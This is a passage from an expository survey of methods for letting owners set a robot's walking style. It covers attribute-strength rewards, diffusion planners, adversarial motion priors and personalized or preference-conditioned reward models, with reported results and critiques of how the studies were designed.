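If A's strengths are the target, B is 1.4 away and C is 4.1 away, so B should earn more than C. If C's strengths are the target, B is 3.6 away and A is 4.1 away, so B should earn more than A. With 200 clips, there are nearly four million ways to pick a target and two other clips to compare.

The owner never sees these numbers. The system finds the target by binary search, starting from the lowest and highest strengths in the data. If softness runs from −8 to 8, the robot first walks at 0. The owner asks for a softer walk, so the target moves up to 4. If that is too soft, the next target is 2, and if the owner then asks for more softness, it becomes 3. Each answer halves the remaining range, so four answers narrow it to a sixteenth of its original size.

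This method is fast, but one wrong answer permanently rules out half the range. If an owner wants a softness of 5 but says by mistake that 4 is too soft, the search will never go above 4. The Bayesian update for weights is less affected by a wrong answer.

Guan and colleagues write that the reward handles the tacit part internally. Its labels can't teach it to do this, because they depend only on softness and step size. A clip with the right softness and step size would count as a perfect match even if the hips twisted grotesquely. Any naturalness has to come from the recorded clips, and will last only while those clips show acceptable walks and the robot stays close to them.

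### Learning small edits

RBA-Global needs a fixed list of attributes because its target vector has one entry for each. The other version, RBA-Local, doesn't use attribute strengths and instead learns to edit the clip the owner has just watched. Its reward function takes that clip, one attribute and a direction as inputs. The function should give the highest total reward to a clip in which that attribute changes slightly but noticeably and the others change as little as possible.

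Engineers supply pairs of clips, such as a walk and a slightly softer version of it. The reward learns to score the softer walk above clips drawn at random from the data, many of which change too much or the wrong thing. Another network compresses the watched clip into a short code, which the reward uses as its reference.

This design can add new attributes without lengthening the target vector, but the pairs are harder to collect than ordinary clips, and engineers may disagree about how much change is small but noticeable. It is also slower for the owner, because a robot that starts out stomping has to become softer in small increments, whereas binary search can jump halfway across the scale.

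### Results with simulated users

Guan and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated tasks with nine attributes in total. For each task they picked 20 target behaviours that were not in the training data. A script played the user by comparing measurements of the robot's behaviour with the target and asking for more or less of an attribute. A trial succeeded if, within 500 answers, the behaviour matched the target to within roughly a tenth to a fifth of each attribute's range. The baseline learned a reward from choices between pairs of clips, as Christiano and colleagues had done for the backflip.

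The table gives the share of targets reached and the average number of answers in the successful trials:

| Task | Attributes | RBA-Global | RBA-Local | Choices between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | Step size, softness | 100%, 3.8 answers | 95%, 5.5 answers | 100%, 84.6 answers |
| Arm lifting an object | Speed, instability | 100%, 2.8 answers | 70%, 12.2 answers | 60%, 159.5 answers |
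| Car changing lanes | Sharpness of steering, distance to the following car | 95%, 4.0 answers | 70%, 7.1 answers | 100%, 162.3 answers |
| Crawling snake | Width of bends, compression, speed | 85%, 4.2 answers | 55%, 6.5 answers | 5%, no average given |

In other variants, the networks received a numerical code for a phrase such as "softness of movement" instead of the attribute's position in a list. RBA-Global did about as well with these phrases, and RBA-Local usually did somewhat better.

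The difference between about 4 answers and about 85 is large, but the test favours attributes. The walker's simulated user wanted only a particular softness and step size. Both attributes were already built into the reward, while the baseline had to learn them. None of the preference was tacit, either. The script measured softness by how fast the robot moved and how fast its feet landed, so an owner who wants brisk steps with gentle landings might find that asking for more softness also slows the robot down.

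The method also moves work from owners to engineers. RBA-Global needed around 200 ranked clips to learn two attributes. Fully ranking 200 clips by comparing two at a time would take people at least about 1,250 comparisons per attribute, or 2,500 for both. Each owner of a walker then answers about 80 fewer questions, so it would take about 30 owners to offset the labelling. The method therefore suits a company with thousands of customers better than an engineer with a single client.

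After each answer, the system searched a large set of runs by the policies that had produced the training data, and showed the run with the highest learned reward. The robots didn't learn new behaviour during these trials, so the experiment gives little evidence about what would happen if a reinforcement learning algorithm were free to exploit errors in that reward.

### Failures at the extremes

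Both versions failed more often when the target was very soft or very reckless. In one trial with the walker, a request for longer steps raised the target step size from 18.51 to 18.62. The robot's steps didn't get any longer, and the search was stuck.

Guan and colleagues checked which of the two networks caused the problem. The strength scores rose and fell with the measured attributes even at the extremes, so the reward was the main cause. This makes sense, because the strength network has to learn one ranking of clips per attribute, while the reward has to learn a different ranking for every possible target. RBA-Local sometimes reproduced the clip it was supposed to edit, for example when the scripted request was for more softness from a robot taking very long steps.

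Precise targets were also hard to reach. When the researchers divided each attribute's range five to ten times more finely, RBA-Global reached between 55% and 80% of the targets, depending on the task. RBA-Local reached 25% to 45%, and the baseline 5% to 35%.

These failures would come up in ordinary use, because an owner who wants the quietest possible walk at night is asking for an extreme. Better networks might fix the reward, but a physical robot also has limits. *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026) tested a style at five intensities on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, with 25 trials at each. Higher intensities made the style easier to recognise but made it more likely that the feet would slip or that the robot would fail to follow the planned motion.

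### AlignDiff: people's labels and a planner

For *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) paid 100 crowd workers to compare pairs of clips, each about three seconds long. For every attribute, the workers said which robot showed more of it or whether the two were equal. This gave 4,000 labelled pairs for each of three simulated robots. The attributes of the two-legged walker were speed, stride length, torso height, a preference for one leg, and "humanness", which no script could have labelled.

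A transformer, a type of network that can relate any part of a sequence to any other, reads the whole clip and gives each attribute a strength, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. Dong and colleagues criticise relative behavioural attributes for reducing everything to scores for single time steps. A single posture may not reveal a limp, for example, because a limp shows in how one stride differs from the next. Guan and colleagues had partly dealt with this in the arm task by giving the network five consecutive states at a time, which is long enough to detect a tremor but much shorter than a stride.

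The other criticism is that a reward can't control a robot by itself. Every change of target requires new training or a search through a library of policies, and Dong and colleagues consider a good enough library impractical. Guan and colleagues had mentioned the alternative of training a policy that takes the attribute strengths as an input, but they chose a reward because they considered it more general and probably more robust.

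AlignDiff uses a diffusion model for the alternative. The model learns to remove noise added to recorded trajectories, and can then turn pure noise into a new trajectory. Its inputs include a target vector and a mask, which marks each attribute with a 1 if the owner cares about it and a 0 if not. The model generates several plans from the robot's current state, and the strength model picks the one closest to the target on the attributes marked 1. The robot carries out that plan's first action and then plans again.

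The mask can't mark an attribute as irrelevant by setting its target to zero, because zero already means as little of the attribute as possible. With a target of zero, an owner who doesn't care about speed would get a very slow robot. When Dong and colleagues used zero for both meanings and also used a simpler network to process the targets, their score for matching targets fell from 0.62 to 0.54 on the walker.

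To find out whether people could see the differences, they had the robots aim for strengths of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on one attribute, shuffled the three videos and asked viewers to put them in order. The study had 424 viewers. Someone who guessed an order would be right 17% of the time. The comparison method in the last column trained a policy on a reward like that of Guan and colleagues:

| Robot | AlignDiff, labels from people | AlignDiff, labels from scripts | Learned reward, labels from people |
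|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 95% | 85% | 16% |
| Two-legged walker | 94% | 70% | 59% |
| Humanoid | 66% | 66% | 0% |

The hopper's only attributes are speed and jump height, which a script can measure exactly, yet people's labels led to videos that were easier to sort than those from the script's labels. Dong and colleagues credit human intuition. A simpler explanation is that the workers marked clips as equal unless they could see a difference, so the model learned strengths that other people could also see.

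The AlignDiff paper also rebuilt the original policy search for the walker. That search scored 0.29 for matching targets, the improved version with a trained policy scored 0.45, and AlignDiff scored 0.62. This comparison is less convincing than the sorting test, because the strength model that graded the results had also helped AlignDiff choose its plans. The robots also started from random states, which put the old search at a disadvantage, since a policy trained for one style of movement often behaved erratically when it took over in the middle of another.

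AlignDiff took 0.29 seconds to choose each action, which is slow for a walking robot, whose controller usually needs to act dozens of times a second. Halving the number of noise-removal steps halved the time and hardly affected the results, but that still allows only about seven actions a second.

### How much softer is "softer"

Binary search uses each request to narrow down where the owner's target lies. Other systems use it to change the current setting by a fixed rule. AlignDiff matches a sentence such as "please run faster" to the nearest one in a stored list and moves the target speed halfway to 1. A request to slow down halves the target speed. If an owner starts at 0.5 and asks for more speed, then for a little less, the target rises to 0.75 and then drops to 0.375. This is slower than at the start, although the owner wanted a speed between 0.5 and 0.75. Binary search would have offered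 0.625.

*Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) treats requests as multipliers. By default, "faster" doubles the robot's speed and "gentler" halves its force, while a phrase such as "just a bit" makes the change smaller. Opposite requests cancel out. The method works without learned strengths because force and speed have physical units, whereas it is unclear what doubling a robot's humanness would mean.

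Users who want to adjust a language model's text face the same problem. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) gives them a seven-point scale for properties such as formality. A setting can be applied by writing the number in the prompt or by steering the model's output directly during generation. Another language model judged that steering changed the writing more per point than prompting did on about 30 of 35 properties. A larger change per point makes the scale more useful, but it isn't necessarily the change the user wanted.

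Language can also provide a rough starting point for comparisons. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025), a language model turns a description of a four-legged robot's style into candidate rewards, and the user then compares the resulting behaviours. The method needed as few as four questions, and its result was 53% closer to the true reward than with comparisons alone.

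### A target strength compared with a weight

A weight on softness says how much softness matters compared with other things. A target strength says how much softness the owner wants. The two lead to different calculations. With weights, the best gait is the one with the highest weighted sum. With targets t₁ and t₂, it is the one whose scores v₁ and v₂ give the lowest

(v₁ − t₁)² + (v₂ − t₂)²

If the weight on softness is positive, a softer walk always scores higher, other things being equal. Chen and colleagues combine their learned scores this way, so their robot is never penalized for being too smooth. If the objective instead sets a target level of softness, a walk that is softer than the target scores lower than one that meets it.

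A target can also select the middle gait, which scored 5.5 on both speed and quietness and which no weights could select. If an owner asks for 6 on both, the middle gait's squared distance from the target is 0.5, compared with 32 each for the brisk gait (10 on speed and 2 on quietness) and the creeping gait (2 and 10).

But a target doesn't specify whether higher or lower scores are better. Suppose an owner who has never seen anything better asks for 5 on speed and 4 on quietness. Even if the robot has a faster and quieter gait that scores 6 on both, it will choose the one that scores exactly 5 and 4. Targets therefore suit properties such as step size, where more is neither better nor worse. Weights suit properties such as energy saving, where the owner wants as much as possible. Quietness may need both, with a minimum that the robot has to reach and no penalty for exceeding it.

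Weights are needed again whenever the robot can't reach the target. If the owner asks for 9 on speed and 7 on quietness, the squared distance is 14.5 for the middle gait and 26 for the brisk one, so the robot chooses the middle gait. If errors in speed count four times as much, the distances become 51.25 and 29, and the robot chooses the brisk gait. An engineer who uses the unweighted squared distance gives both errors equal weight, perhaps without noticing. If the strengths are learned, the spread of the scores also affects this balance, as it does with weights.

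AlignDiff's mask is a coarse weight, since an attribute counts fully or not at all. The planner in *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also allows weights in between. It steers a wheeled robot among pedestrians, and an operator sets four styles between −1 and 1: how much distance the robot keeps, on which side it passes, how readily it yields and how much it avoids moving through groups. Each style also has a separate weight that determines how strongly the planner imposes it. The operator can therefore ask for slightly more distance with a high weight, or for much more with a low weight, which lets the robot fall short. The planner divides a fixed total weight among the styles in use, so each has less influence when the operator sets several.

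Schaible and colleagues trained the planner on demonstrations that each varied only one style, and the planner combines styles when the robot is in use. Varying one style across its range gave better trade-offs between efficiency and considerate behaviour than any of the fixed-behaviour planners they compared it with. The differences in style also appeared on a real robot.

SoGuDiff's scale for distance is easier to interpret than a learned strength, because it sets the radius of a zone around each pedestrian, from about 0.5 to 3.7 metres. In AlignDiff, 0.9 means nine tenths of the way from the weakest example in the data to the strongest, so the same setting would mean a softer walk after engineers added softer clips. The drawback is that SoGuDiff's demonstrations came from a planner with hand-written formulas for each social convention, so an engineer had already made explicit what the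 robot was to learn.

### What the names mean

As with learned objectives, someone has to name the attributes and label examples of them. Guan and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a network without labels to find the main ways their clips differed. The network grouped similar clips together but had trouble with subtle differences and did not put the clips in a meaningful order.

Engineers need less hand labelling when a program can measure the attribute. *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (2026) uses short labelling programs, which users can write quickly for many styles. This approach works only for styles that somebody can already define.

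For humanness, Dong and colleagues had to rely on their workers' judgment. When three workers judged the same 100 pairs, they all agreed on 84% of the pairs for speed and 72% for humanness. Without the pairs that people called equal, the figures were 99% and 86%. Humanness also took more data to learn. Cutting the labels from 3,200 to 800 lowered the model's accuracy on humanness from 88% to 79%, but hardly affected the other attributes.

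The instructions made it easier for workers to reach 86% agreement on such a vague word, because they said that a robot that fell, shook or stood unsteadily should count as less human. The resulting scale mostly separates robots that can walk from robots that can't. With humanness set to 0.1, the simulated humanoid collapsed and convulsed. At 0.5 it moved on one leg, and at 0.9 it walked on both. An owner choosing a gait for a working robot cares about differences near the top of the scale, but the study didn't measure agreement there. One person may picture a relaxed stroll and another a march.

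Changing one attribute can unintentionally change another. *EMA* (2026), which generates human motion with an adjustable level of effort, had 21 people rate videos separately for effort and for how human the motion looked. The researchers expected more effort to make the motion less convincing. Asking about both is a sensible precaution with a robot too, since a softer walk may also look furtive.

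The most direct evidence on how people interpret such words comes from *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026), a study of descriptions of school essays. Some descriptions were precise, and others were as loose as "the ideas should be well argued". In the study, 62 people said what the descriptions meant or rated how open to interpretation they were. Descriptions rated as more open received more distinct interpretations (correlation of 0.73). But individuals often disagreed about how open a given description was, so an owner may think a word is clear when the engineer reads it differently.

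Asking for clarification helped, but more conversation didn't always make the meaning clearer. A description's rated openness fell by an average of 1.94 points on a five-point scale when each turn of a dialogue made it more specific, but rose by 0.73 points when someone brought up a new aspect halfway through. Holter and colleagues therefore built a system that estimates how many readings a description still allows and asks questions until few enough readings remain to write a program that measures the attribute.

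An engineer could do much the same before ranking any clips, by asking the owner whether "softer" refers to the sound of the feet, the force of the landing or the speed of the legs. Some owners will know at once, but others will only be able to answer by pointing to a walk that has the right quality.

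## Representing a style by example motions and learned codes

An owner who can't describe the walk they want, but can point to an example, can give the engineer a recording of it. The recording represents the style, so nobody has to name softness or any other attribute. The engineer then has to turn the recording into a reward.

### Rewarding movement that passes for a recording

The most direct way is to make the robot track the clip frame by frame. At each moment, the reward falls as the robot's pose gets further from the pose in the clip. This requires a clock to keep the robot in step with the clip and a hand-designed error measure. With dozens of clips, it also requires a planner to pick which one to follow. An owner who shows the engineer a clip of a cat probably wants the robot to move like the cat, not to repeat its exact steps.

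Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, replaced the frame-by-frame comparison with a classifier, which they call an adversarial motion prior. They developed it for animated characters in a physics simulator. Training repeats four steps:

1. The character moves according to its current policy.
2. The classifier looks at two successive states, a thirtieth of a second apart, and scores how much the change between them resembles the recordings.
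3. The system turns this score into a style reward, adds a task reward (for example, for walking at a given speed) and updates the policy.
4. The classifier trains on a new mixture of recorded and generated movement, aiming to give 1 to the recordings and −1 to the character.

If D is the classifier's score, the style reward is

max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

An obvious fake scores −1 and earns no reward, while a movement that the classifier mistakes for a recording scores 1 and earns a reward of 1. As the character improves, the classifier has to detect subtler differences, and the policy then learns to remove those too. If the classifier can't distinguish the character's movements from the recordings at all, its best estimate is 0, which earns the character a reward of 0.75.

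The classifier receives the speed of the pelvis, the angles and velocities of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet. It receives no information about the task, so the same recordings can be used for many tasks. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give the style reward relative to the task reward, and Peng and colleagues weighted them equally.

A simulated humanoid trained on seven minutes of walking, jogging and running by eight people learned to change gait as its target speed rose, although the reward didn't specify when to switch. It learned a zombie's shamble from a single 18-second clip. From another set of clips it learned to walk stealthily, which is close to what the owner of a patrol robot wants. With clips of people getting up added to its training, it also learned to tuck into a roll as it fell forwards, which none of the clips showed.

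Tracking copies a single clip more accurately than the motion prior does. On a walking clip, the humanoid's joints were off by an average of 1.8 centimetres with tracking and 3.0 centimetres with the motion prior. The motion prior failed to reproduce a front flip at all, and the humanoid shuffled forwards to avoid falling.

### A dog's movement on a robot

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, applied the method to a real four-legged robot, the A1. Their recordings showed a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning, and lasted 4.5 seconds in total. After adapting the dog's movement to the robot's body, they used it in place of 13 hand-designed style terms, many of which also appear in the expert's reward for the Go2. The table gives the speed each policy reached in simulation and its cost of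 transport, which is the power it used divided by its weight and speed:

| Style reward | Speed when told 0.8 m/s | Cost of transport | Speed when told 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog recordings | 0.77 | 0.93 | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 13 hand-designed terms | 0.88 | 1.37 | 1.67 | 1.41 |
| None | 0.82 | 8.00 | 1.61 | 5.18 |

The policy with no style reward followed the commands best, but it did so by vibrating its legs so violently that the team thought it too risky to run on the real robot. Training with the dog recordings led to a cost of transport 21% to 32% lower, depending on the speed, than training with the hand-designed reward terms, even though nobody had asked for efficiency. Escontrela and colleagues credit evolution, which made dogs efficient walkers. Engineers still use motion priors on four-legged robots to avoid writing reward terms by hand, as in *PALo* (2025).

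### Keeping the style after a push

When somebody bumps into a robot, it has to take an odd step to stay upright, and a reward for matching a motion clip penalises that step. In *Predictive Style Matching*, Nedelchev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) instead let the target change with the robot's situation. They first train a network on recordings of people walking, adapted to the Unitree G1 humanoid. The network uses the last half second of leg movement and the commanded velocity to predict 17 joint angles for the waist and arms, along with eight measures of the gait and body, such as step length and step width.

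During reinforcement learning, the robot gets more reward the closer it comes to these predictions. If it stumbles, the network predicts how a stumbling person's arms would move, rather than the pose a clip would have reached by then. The style reward starts only after the robot has learned to balance, much as the aibo team increased its noise penalty only after its robot could walk. Once trained, the robot doesn't need the network.

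Nedelchev and colleagues used dynamic time warping to measure how far each policy's movement was from a human reference. This method stretches the timing of two recordings until they match as well as possible, then adds up the squared differences that remain. Suppose a person's arm passes through 0, 10, 20, 10 and 0 degrees, and the robot's arm does the same one frame late. Comparing them frame by frame gives four errors of 10 degrees, whose squares add up to 400. Warping pairs the robot's first two frames with the person's first frame, so the distance is zero.

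They compared their method with plain reinforcement learning, which had no style reward, and with policies that each tracked one clip. They then repeated the walks with sudden pushes:

| Policy | Upper-body distance | Gait distance | Falls when pushed | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 2.41 | 0.81 | 4.1% | about 0.9 s |
| Predictive Style Matching | 0.31 | 0.21 | 4.4% | about 0.9 s |
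| Tracking a clip | Lowest | Lowest | 21.5% | 1.8 s |

Tracking came closest to the reference because the team trained it on the same clip they used for scoring. It coped worst with sideways pushes, where the steps needed to recover differ most from the clip. This fits the explanation that the reward for matching the clip hindered recovery.

The distances somewhat favour the new method because they weight errors in the upper-body joints the same way its reward does. Nobody rated how natural the walks looked. Nedelchev and colleagues also criticise adversarial motion priors for giving one score for the whole body, which doesn't show which joint is wrong and constrains the legs during recovery. This criticism is plausible, but they didn't train a motion prior for comparison.

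### A runway walk

Strict tracking can still work well when nothing disturbs the robot. In *Learning Expressive Humanoid Locomotion from Monocular Runway Videos for Robot Fashion Shows*, Kolesnichenko, Cardenas and Kim (2026) used ordinary video to teach a Booster K1 humanoid to walk like a fashion model. Their software estimates the person's movement in three dimensions, fits it to the robot's joints, corrects the contact between feet and floor, and trains a policy to track the resulting motion.

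The robot walked along a five-metre line 20 times, taking about 23 steps each time, and never fell. The team measured step width, the sideways distance between one foot placement and the next, because earlier research had found that runway styles differ in how much the legs cross. Step widths ranged from 5.1 to 11.4 centimetres in the robot's standard walk and from −0.8 to 1.8 centimetres in the runway walk, where a negative number means the feet crossed.

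The difference in step width is far too large to be due to chance, even though the comparison used only 12 steps of the standard walk and 23 of the runway walk. The evidence on falls is less conclusive. A robot that falls on one walk in ten would still complete 20 in a row about 12% of the time, and nobody pushed this robot to test its balance. Narrow steps alone can't establish that the walk has the right style, and Kolesnichenko and colleagues leave asking fashion experts about that to future work.

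This method appeals to owners because videos are easy to find. But each policy reproduces only one walk, so an owner who likes the walk but wants it slower needs another video or a different method.

### How human a trained walk is

A robot's walk can look human but differ mechanically from a person's. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 adults with a Unitree G1 humanoid robot at 28 speeds from 0.5 to 1.85 metres per second. The robot used its manufacturer's controller, which combines reinforcement learning with imitation.

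The robot's hip and knee angles followed the human pattern closely, with correlations typically above 0.8. Its ankle angles matched less well, especially at low speeds, and so did the forces. People push off with the ankle and get some of the energy back from their tendons. The robot has no tendons and did much more of the work with its knees. Its left and right legs also shared the work unequally. At 0.5 metres per second, the index of this imbalance was 3.37 for the robot and 0.31 for people. At 1.5 metres per second, the values were 0.25 and 0.14.

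The people walked on a treadmill and the robot walked on the floor, which may explain a little of the difference between their gaits. But Feng and colleagues found that the robot's gait was least human at low speeds, which are the speeds an owner who wants quiet at night will mostly ask for.

The imbalance between the legs also points to a weakness in judging movement a moment at a time. A motion prior's classifier receives only two states, a thirtieth of a second apart. If the recordings contain both long and short strides, the classifier could accept every moment of a limp in which the robot takes long strides with one leg and short ones with the other.

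### What a recording leaves out

A recording shows how somebody moved, but not why the owner likes the movement. Suppose the owner chooses a clip of a cat because cats are silent. The classifier takes in data on joints and feet but no sound, so it rewards the crouch, the pauses and the placing of the paws. A robot with hard feet instead of soft pads might copy the movement perfectly and still click across the floorboards, and the engineer couldn't tell from the clip that the owner wanted silence. Inferring weights from demonstrations at least gives a reason that applies to new gaits, though only in terms of objectives that somebody has measured.

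Recordings also limit what the robot can do. When Peng and colleagues used only walking clips, the humanoid never ran, however fast the target speed, and it earned 46% of the maximum task reward, compared with 90% with the full set of clips. Adding clips doesn't always help, because a policy trained on a large and varied set tends to imitate only a few of the behaviours in it. This failure is known as mode collapse, and it means that a robot given ten of its owner's favourite walks may learn only one of them.

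### A code for each person

Two people can like the same clip for different reasons, and a person's taste may not appear in any clip. The alternative is to represent the person with a short list of numbers, often called a code, which a network can learn from their choices. Nobody has to decide in advance what the numbers should measure.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version. An encoder combines several of one person's comparisons, each consisting of two options and the person's choice, into a code z. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so the scores in the Bradley–Terry model become r(A, z) and r(B, z), and the same option can score differently for different people.

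The two networks train together on many people's answers. The encoder reads some of a person's comparisons, and the reward model predicts that person's choices, which it can do only if the code carries the relevant information. Besides the data developers usually collect, training requires only a label showing which answers came from the same person.

The encoder gives a range for each number in the code instead of a single value. A wide range means the answers so far fit several kinds of person, and the system can choose the next question to narrow it. In a simulated control task, choosing questions this way halved how many questions were needed.

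For language models, Poddar and colleagues simulated two users from a dataset of rated responses. One always preferred the more helpful response and the other the more honest one, and the researchers kept only pairs of responses on which the two users disagreed. An ordinary reward model was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Given two to eight of a user's answers, the new method was right 75% of the time. With four kinds of user, its accuracy fell to 61%, compared with 53% for the ordinary model. It was also more accurate than earlier methods when the researchers reversed a quarter of the user's answers.

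*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the reward model can also learn to ignore the code. This happens because the text of the two responses is often enough to predict most answers, and noisy answers make the code unreliable. Everyone then gets the same reward, although the system still produces a code for each person. The study examined the encoder by reversing every answer, as if the user had exactly the opposite taste. Developers can use the same test, since a code that hardly changes when all the answers are reversed doesn't reflect the person's taste.

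### Mixing shared features

Most of the newer methods simplify the reward model. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write each user's reward as

r = λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + …

where the φs are features that a network computes from the response and the λs are the user's own weights. This is the familiar weighted sum, except that nobody has chosen or named the objectives. The network learns them from a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. If many of the same people prefer the shorter response in pair after pair, one feature that tracks length will explain a large part of the table.

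For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and fits only their weights, one for each of about six features. This is a convex problem, so the fit can't get stuck at a poor local optimum. The system asks the user about the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain, and 15 such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared their method with that of Poddar and colleagues and with PAL, which gives each user an ideal point and ranks responses by how close they come to it, rather like a target for attribute strengths. The simulated users each had two fixed tastes, such as a liking for concise answers:

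| Method | After 5 answers | After 10 answers | After 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Encoder and code | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Ideal point | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The paper describes these figures in one place as win rates over the original model's responses and in another as a measure of how well each method predicts choices. On either reading, the encoder does as well after five answers but does not improve with the second ten.

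The team also tested the method on 28 volunteers. Each first made 15 comparisons, from which the system learned their weights. They then chose 15 times between a standard GPT-4o response and one adapted to them, without knowing that the purpose had changed. They picked the adapted response 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. This is the best evidence here that such codes work for real people, especially since the features came entirely from simulated users.

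In an existing dataset called PRISM, participants had written their own instructions for how a language model should respond to them. Responses that followed these instructions beat unadapted ones 62% of the time, while responses based on five comparisons won 77% of the time and those based on ten won 80%. Language models playing the participants supplied many of the comparisons and also judged the results, so the experiment shows only that imitated people's choices reveal more than the participants' written instructions, not that real people's choices reveal more than they can write down.

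Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) developed almost the same design at Google DeepMind in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. They note that people may not know which features their preferences depend on. Each of their simulated users either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, which makes 8,192 possible users. From ten examples, the method predicted a new user's choices about 70% of the time, and it adapted well with 30. On the four-user test, it scored 61.6%, almost exactly the same as the encoder.

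Given the same ten examples, the large language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance, but much stronger models now exist. Few real people care about adverbs, so a language model biased toward common tastes might also do better with ordinary users.

The features have to be learned from data that records which person gave each answer. When Barreto and colleagues took the features of an ordinary reward model and fitted only the weights to each user, the result was no better than not adapting. Training a model on everyone's average does little to make it represent the things people disagree about. According to their theory, collecting more answers from the same people also leaves an error that only new people can remove. If nobody in the training data minded scratched floors, there may be no feature for them, in which case the weights can't express an owner's objection to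 scratches, however many questions the owner answers.

*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) applies the same representation to robots. It uses a user's choices to infer their weights on learned features of the robot's behaviour, with the Bayesian update described earlier. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses the encoder's ranges to combine the weights estimated from each answer, so that clear answers count for more than vague ones. For example, if one answer gives an estimate of 0 with a variance of 1 and another gives 1 with a variance of 0.25, the combined estimate is 0.8, with a variance of 0.2.

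### Reading and correcting a code

Unlike weights on speed and quietness, weights on learned features have no fixed meaning, even when they predict every choice correctly. Suppose a system has learned one feature for speed and another for quietness, and gives an owner weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Another system might learn the sum of speed and quietness as one feature and speed minus quietness as the other. The same owner then gets weights of 0.5 and 0.3, because

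0.8 × speed + 0.2 × quietness = 0.5 × (speed + quietness) + 0.3 × (speed − quietness)

Both systems rank every gait identically, so no number of comparisons could show which features are the real ones. Shenfeld and colleagues describe this ambiguity as an obstacle to stable training. It also makes it harder for people to find out what the system has inferred about them.

Labels can help people interpret the features. Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the responses that scored highest and lowest on each feature and asked it to describe the difference. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal", and some matched the tastes built into the simulated users. Nobody knew the true tastes of the 28 volunteers, so a similar check on their weights would be much harder. A label is also a guess made after training, and the feature may respond to something else the examples share.

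If the objective has a named weight on speed, an owner who finds the patrol robot too slow can raise it. With a learned code, the owner can only answer more questions and watch whether the walk improves, without knowing which number in the code was wrong or what else will change. A recording is easier to correct than a code, because the owner can watch the clip, see that it shows the wrong walk and choose another.

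## Training one policy to follow a changing preference

An engineer can train a policy on the owner's weights, but each correction to the weights then requires another training run. An owner who finds the patrol robot slightly too slow has to wait for a new policy, and may then find that one slightly too loud. A preference-conditioned policy avoids the wait by taking the weights as an input, alongside what the robot observes, so changing the weights changes the robot's behaviour. Lu and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues relied on such policies when they inferred weights from demonstrations and instructions.

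### How the preference enters training

Training repeats four steps:

1. The system draws weights at random, such as 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on quietness, and usually keeps them for one episode, which here means one practice walk.
2. The policy receives these weights with every observation and chooses the robot's actions.
3. Each step earns a reward for speed and a reward for quietness, and the system adds them up using the episode's weights.
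4. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward the robot can still expect. Actions that lead to more than the critic expected become more likely, and actions that lead to less become less likely.

The critic needs the weights too, because the same situation can promise different returns. A robot in full stride is about to earn a lot for speed but little for quietness. The whole procedure maximises

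J(θ) = average over w of [ w · v(θ, w) ]

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and v(θ, w) is the return vector it earns when its input is w.

Suppose a long stride earns 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for quietness, and a short one earns 0.3 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on quietness, the long stride is worth 0.74 and the short one 0.40. With the weights swapped, they are worth 0.26 and 0.70. A policy that ignores the weights has to use the same stride in both cases, so it averages 0.50 with the long stride or 0.55 with the short one. Switching strides to suit the weights raises the average to 0.72, which is why training tends to make the policy use the weights it is given.

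Sharing one policy also avoids learning the same skills twice. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out that the best policies for similar weights often have a lot in common.

### Setting the weights by watching

Once the policy is trained, the owner can move a slider while the robot walks and stop when the gait looks right, without knowing what a weight of 0.8 means. As with picking a finished gait from the Pareto front, the owner chooses after training, but doesn't have to go through a long list of gaits.

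Some preferences can even be set by touch. Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, trained a Booster T1 humanoid to balance following commands against giving way when somebody pushes it. If v is the robot's velocity, v_c the commanded velocity and F the push, the two rewards are

r_command = exp(−|v − v_c|² / σ)

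r_yield = exp(−|v − kF|² / σ)

where k converts a push into a velocity and σ sets the tolerance. If the command is to walk forwards and a hand pushes backwards, no velocity earns full marks on both. The robot has no force sensor, so another network infers the push from its recent movements.

In simulation, Leng and colleagues changed the weight given to commands every four seconds during a 12-second walk, and the robot's behaviour changed each time without retraining. An owner could lean against such a robot and lower the weight until it gave way as easily as they wanted.

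*AMOR* (2025) describes a policy for animated characters and robots that copies recorded motions and whose reward weights can still be adjusted after training. A person doesn't have to set these weights, because a second policy learns to vary them over time so that the movement matches a reference more closely.

### Testing whether the policy follows its input

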